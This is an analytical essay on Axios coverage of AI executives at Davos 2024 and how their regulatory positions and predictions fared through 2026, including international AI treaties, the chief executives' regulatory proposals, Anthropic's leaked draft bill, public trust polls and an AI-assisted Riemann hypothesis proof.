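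Alison Snyder, an Axios editor, interviewed Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Heath wrote at least part of the item. It is the week's clearest example of Heath writing about a lab leader, and the coverage is gentle. Ibrahim said she was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because developers had begun working with each other and with governments on the risks. She thought young people would be easier to teach an ethical framework for AI than older people. The item in the 17 January edition credits DeepMind with discovering 2.2 million possible new materials, but doesn't mention that the company had identified only about 380,000 of them as the most stable. It includes no "Reality check" and quotes no outside chemist.

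Ibrahim and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, appeared in a sponsored segment at an Axios reception in Davos in 2023, according to Axios (2023). Nothing suggests that this shaped the 2024 item, but readers might have wanted to know about it.

Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, had helped negotiate the EU AI Act. Axios (2024) lists Allen, Fried and Heath as the interviewers of Altman, Karp and Maydell on the Wednesday, but does not specify who interviewed whom. Fried interviewed Altman and Allen interviewed Karp, so Heath almost certainly interviewed Maydell, but this is an inference. Fried had appeared with Maydell at the 2023 reception, so it is easy to credit Fried with this interview by mistake.

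Maydell was asked what would happen in the "legal vacuum" before the last parts of the act apply in 2026. She replied that action by the EU, the G7 and the UN had made companies realise that rules were coming, and that many were "already thinking in that manner". She said there had been "a little bit of uncertainty" around some European AI companies over whether the act should cover general-purpose models, but she believed they would want to build democratic values into their products.

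Maydell was relying on goodwill and on companies preparing early. Early preparation is plausible, because a company that expects a law in two years has reason not to build a product the law will forbid. But she named nothing that companies would have to do in the meantime, and her account of the disagreement was mild. In December, Axios had reported that Germany, France, Italy and Poland would not sign off on the deal until they saw a final text, and that France's digital minister intended to keep negotiating on behalf of "innovators". Maydell said then that there was no need to panic. She was more worried about elections. In a longer version of the Washington Post's article, published by IOL, she found AI companies more open about their social effects than social media companies had been five years earlier, but wanted some of the business hype to go to "values and defending democracy".

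### A survey of executives who already used AI

Heath's 16 January edition of Axios AI+ reported a Deloitte survey of 2,800 executives under the headline "Execs admit they're not ready for AI wave". Only one in four thought their organisation was well prepared to handle AI's governance and risks, and one in five said the same of AI skills.

Deloitte's *Now decides next* (2024) explains that the firm surveyed 2,835 people between October and December 2023. These were atypical executives, deliberately chosen from large organisations that were already piloting or using generative AI. On governance and risk, 41% rated their organisations only slightly prepared or not prepared at all. The selection, which the item doesn't mention, makes this result more worrying, since companies that had not started were presumably even less ready. However, respondents were rating their own employers, and Deloitte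 sells advice to companies that feel unprepared.

The item also missed the finding closest to Heath's beat, which was that 78% of respondents agreed on a need for more global regulation of AI, according to Deloitte's press release (2024). Eight months earlier, Heath had put the chance of such regulation at zero in a headline. The finding deserved a bullet because it showed that companies that buy AI, and not only those that sell it, wanted rules.

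### The pursuit of AGI

During Davos week, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term aim was to build and openly release artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Scott Rosenberg and Heath led the 22 January edition with the news. They cautioned that Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could not clearly define AGI "or how they will know they've achieved it". Zuckerberg had told The Verge that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" and that the important thing was breadth, including the ability to reason and have intuition.

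The second half of their charge is stronger than the first. OpenAI's charter had since 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind researchers had published a scale of AGI levels in November 2023. But the definitions differed, and none came with an agreed test. OpenAI's doesn't specify how to count the work or who would count it. The definition also mattered commercially, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could license, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. Rosenberg and Heath don't mention that clause, which would have given readers a concrete reason to care about a definition.

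They quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's own chief AI scientist, for the other side, from a Davos side event. He said that a cat can plan a jump onto furniture and a 10-year-old can learn in one go to clear the table and load the dishwasher, but no robot could do either. He blamed the software rather than the machinery and concluded that researchers were "missing something really, really big". He said he would be happy if AI reached the intelligence of a cat by the end of his career.

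LeCun's doubts deserve some weight because they were awkward for his employer, although he had argued for years that language models were not enough and was working on an alternative. His examples are all physical, so they give reason to doubt that a machine will soon do everything a person can, but much less reason to doubt that one will soon do most office work. Someone who meant only the latter by AGI could agree with him and still expect it soon. Altman had told Fried the day before Zuckerberg's announcement that what mattered most was that the models' "generalized intelligence keeps increasing". Without an agreed measure, LeCun and Altman could disagree about the pace of progress while partly talking about different things.

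### Optimism and fear

Axios's summary on 20 January, by Nicholas Johnston and Neil Irwin, was headlined "Optimism of the elites". It described the week as buoyant and AI as "primed to unleash a golden age of efficiency, productivity and economic growth". Two days earlier, the Washington Post had reported that heads of state, billionaires and chief executives were "aligned in their anxieties" about misinformation, lost jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor countries.

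Much of the difference comes from whom the reporters quoted. For optimism about AI, Johnston and Irwin relied on the head of Salesforce's AI business, the US head of KPMG and Altman, all of whom had AI products or advice to sell. The Post relied more on politicians and officials, including the Swiss president, the UN Secretary-General and Maydell. From Altman's interview with Fried, Axios quoted his promise that the next model would do "a lot, lot more", while the Post quoted "I'm nervous about this". Neither account is wrong, but "elite" covers both groups, and each headline applies to only part of it. The Post's headline claimed that the elite had embraced AI and now feared it. That goes further than the article, which also reports "tremendous excitement" about AI's economic potential.

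Johnston and Irwin did include a "Reality check" citing the Forum's annual risk report, in which 30% of about 1,500 experts saw an elevated risk of global catastrophe within two years and 63% within ten. But they left out the report's ranking of AI-powered misinformation as the biggest risk of all, as described in the Associated Press story *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’* (Chan and Keaten, 2024). Including it would have tested the golden age claim directly. Heath is not named as a writer of the summary, and his own work that week was mostly more sceptical, except for the Ibrahim item.

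### What interviewers can get from a stage

Altman gave so many interviews that he repeated some of his lines. He told Fried that 2023 had taught him not to let "important but not urgent problems fester", and the next day he told Zakaria's audience not to leave "important but not urgent problems" hanging. The Economist (2024) interviewed him with Microsoft's Satya Nadella on the same day as Fried did, and found the pair upbeat and mostly "singing from the same hymn sheet".

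Qualcomm paid for the session at Axios House, and its chief executive had a slot to promote AI that runs on phones and cars. Fried still asked Altman difficult questions about a lawsuit, a military contract policy, his firing and his private investments. Zakaria's panel, part of the Forum's official programme, was gentler in places, largely because five guests shared 45 minutes. Zakaria asked about Altman's firing with 42 seconds left. He had earlier asked what humans would still do best, and Hetzner (2024), in *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, found Altman's answer about the popularity of chess unconvincing. These sessions suggest that the time available and the wording of the questions affected how hard Altman was pressed more than sponsorship did.

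The most effective questions asked for a fact or a commitment. Altman could not give a prepared answer about Sutskever's job status, and his failure to say yes or no to a fully licensed model gave the audience some indication of how much OpenAI depended on unlicensed text. A recording also lets anyone check whether the reporter described the exchange fairly. But an interviewer on stage can't stop to verify an answer. The Intercept learned about OpenAI's military policy by reading the policy page. Before Altman defended OpenAI's election rules to Fried, the Post had looked at whether the company enforced them.

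## 2024 to 2026: how the reported positions and predictions held up

By December 2026, readers could check much of what the executives had said in Davos and much of what Heath had predicted about them. One of his smaller warnings, from 2023, was that a later president could reverse Biden's executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### International rules without a disaster

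Heath's larger forecast was that global AI rules would probably come only after a catastrophe. Governments have since set up several international arrangements for AI, none following an AI disaster. How much this weakens the forecast depends on whether those arrangements count as rules.

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed the following February. The treaty legally binds governments to ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, does not provide for inspections of companies such as OpenAI, and excludes national defence. It takes effect only after five ratifications,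 at least three from Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number a year after it opened for signature.

The UN has gone less far. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments talk, but they hardly count as regulation because neither can order a company to do anything.

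The EU can give such orders. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply in 27 countries, including to American companies that sell there. They are the clearest evidence against Heath's original wording, though not against a narrower claim about rules for the whole world.

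No binding regime for advanced AI yet includes both the United States and China, and their approaches have been diverging. China and 28 other countries created their own initiative in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. At a G20 meeting in early September, the Trump administration urged other governments not to copy Europe's approach. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that Europe and the United States often address the same concerns anyway, with American safeguards coming through court cases and state laws.

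Officials in Washington changed their minds about AI risk in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials had spent months dismissing warnings about AI and national security. By September the administration had a voluntary scheme for reviewing some models before release, with up to 30 days' access for the government, though Axios reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. This gives Heath some support, since a shock moved the government after arguments had failed to. But the shock was a demonstration of what a model could do, which makes it more like the ozone measurements than Hiroshima.

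### What three chief executives proposed

In 2023 Heath complained that AI executives supported regulation in theory but acted inconsistently. Over about five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a proposal detailed enough to show what they were asking for.

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* came first, on 10 June. Amodei explains that Anthropic had until then mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests, because nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write stricter ones. He now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that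 could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* summarises this as a federal agency that can block releases "from Day 1". Amodei is less definite about the agency, and would accept testing by either a government body or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The Axios summary omits that choice, which mattered a great deal in October.

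Demis Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from open-source AI. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above the threshold would count as a frontier model. Companies would at first share these models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

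Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the proposed watchdog running before the end of the year. He didn't say when review would change from voluntary to compulsory, and companies would presumably have a say in whether the tests were ready. The White House reviewed a similar proposal, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

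Sam Altman's plan was the most international. In a Financial Times article on 1 July, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks, and provide access to the best models to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He named the IAEA as one precedent, as he had in 2023 and at a summit in India in February 2026, so he has been consistent on this point. SiliconANGLE said enforcement would be difficult because outsiders can see very little of how a company trains a model, whereas an inspector can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant.

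By June 2026, OpenAI was proposing less strict domestic rules than Altman had in 2023, when he asked the Senate for an agency that could refuse or revoke a licence. Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan, the outside evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Altman had made licensing conditional on models becoming far more capable, as OpenAI's did over those three years.

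OpenAI shifted its position again in September, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them. All four had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature, so the endorsement came after most of the opportunities to weaken them. He named no bill in Congress that OpenAI would support.

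Heath's description "inconsistent" is less complete than it was in 2023, because Anthropic has helped pass disclosure laws in California and New York and OpenAI has endorsed specific state bills. These are actions, even if some required little sacrifice. Other executives' positions were less clear. Axios listed Elon Musk among those who praised Hassabis's plan in July, but at the G20 meeting in September he recommended an environment "relatively free of regulation".

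### Regulatory capture and Anthropic's leaked bill

The usual objection to such plans is regulatory capture. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. David Sacks, the investor Trump had picked as his AI adviser, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he warns that models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraints.

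All three companies want the rules to apply only to the most powerful models, which addresses the concern about small firms. They have a weaker answer about open models, which anyone can download. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a file from thousands of other people's computers. A regulator couldn't reverse the release of an open model, so it would have to be stricter beforehand. That would hurt competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would also be a sensible precaution if the model is dangerous. The same rule can serve both the public and the company that proposes it, and the wording of a bill is better evidence of whom it serves than arguments about Amodei's motives.

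On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the department, and the companies they tested could pay them. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

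The draft is noticeably weaker than what Amodei published in June. It does not include automated AI research, one of his four dangers, among the grounds for blocking a model. He also wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, but the draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Stanciuc that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and thought it might make it even harder to stop a dangerous model.

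Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. A spokesperson first said that the bill represented the company's published framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave a longer reply, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that lawmakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not constrain state or federal regulation. He promised to revise the section on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

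Cimino's best argument was that the power to halt a model is substantial and a judge would guard against its abuse. Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse. In June a Commerce Department order had briefly forced it to withdraw two models, and in August a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist it. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. A judge would still review the case under that arrangement, so it is hard to see why the draft needed the slower procedure.

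Amodei responded on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that he had not read the text, that his team had exceeded its task by producing a complete document, and that the wording on state laws was too broad. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his commitments for the coming months. He said Anthropic will support internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and powers to delay or stop a dangerous release. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

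These commitments are specific enough for a reporter to hold him to. They also contradict a document his staff had given lawmakers, and he made them only after the leak and the criticism. Without Politico, the public would have known about the June essay but not the draft that Congress had. TIME had found a similar gap between OpenAI's public and private positions in 2023.

### Public opinion and the midterms

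In March 2024 Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* reported new figures from the public relations firm Edelman, which showed that the share of people who trusted companies that develop AI had fallen over five years from 61% to 53% worldwide, and from 50% to 35% in the United States. The article also gives American figures by party, with trust at 38% among Democrats, 25% among independents and 24% among Republicans. These don't fit the 35% total, which would require more than three quarters of the sample to be Democrats. The party figures probably come from a different question or survey, but the article doesn't explain the mismatch.

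Edelman's poll of five countries in November 2025 found that 32% of Americans trusted AI, compared with 87% of people in China. The poll asked about the technology, not the companies, so the American figure can't show a further fall from 35%. The gap between the two countries fits the pattern Axios had reported, in which people in developing countries accept AI more readily than people in rich ones. Edelman advises companies on how to win trust, so it has an interest in finding that trust is low.

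Low trust doesn't necessarily affect votes. Heath inferred from a 2023 poll that Congress might leave AI regulation until after the 2024 election. He was right, and if anything too optimistic. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation was still largely stalled in late November 2026.

The midterm elections that month may have changed this. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Stanton reports the view that voters sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". But Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local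 races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that groups in favour of safety rules did well. Politicians notice such results even when AI didn't decide the election, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

### Scientific discovery and LeCun's doubts

Altman's Davos forecast that AI would speed up scientific discovery has come true most clearly in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification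 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

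Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof within days. A new drug must be tested in people, and Amodei puts the usual time from candidate to approval at seven to eight years. In August he conceded, in remarks quoted by Fortune, that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their "big promises to benefit the world". Discovery had sped up, but most of the benefits that executives described in Davos had not materialized.

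Yann LeCun had said in Davos that AI researchers were still missing something big. Even so, language models proved capable of original intellectual work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach to the proof, as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

LeCun's examples, though, were physical tasks, such as a cat jumping or a child loading the dishwasher for the first time. A proof about prime numbers is not evidence about either. In September 2025, the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, so a machine can now do part of what LeCun said none could. But Figure had trained its model on recorded examples of the task, and LeCun's point was about how little practice the child needs. He has kept to his view, and gave up his job at Meta to start a company that builds models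 of the physical world.

The disagreement is still partly about what AGI means. Rosenberg and Heath complained in January 2024 that the companies could not say how they would know when they had achieved it. Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, and wrote in July 2026 that it was probably a few years away. In September, however, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might eventually see GPT-6 Astra, which the company had just released, as the arrival of AGI.
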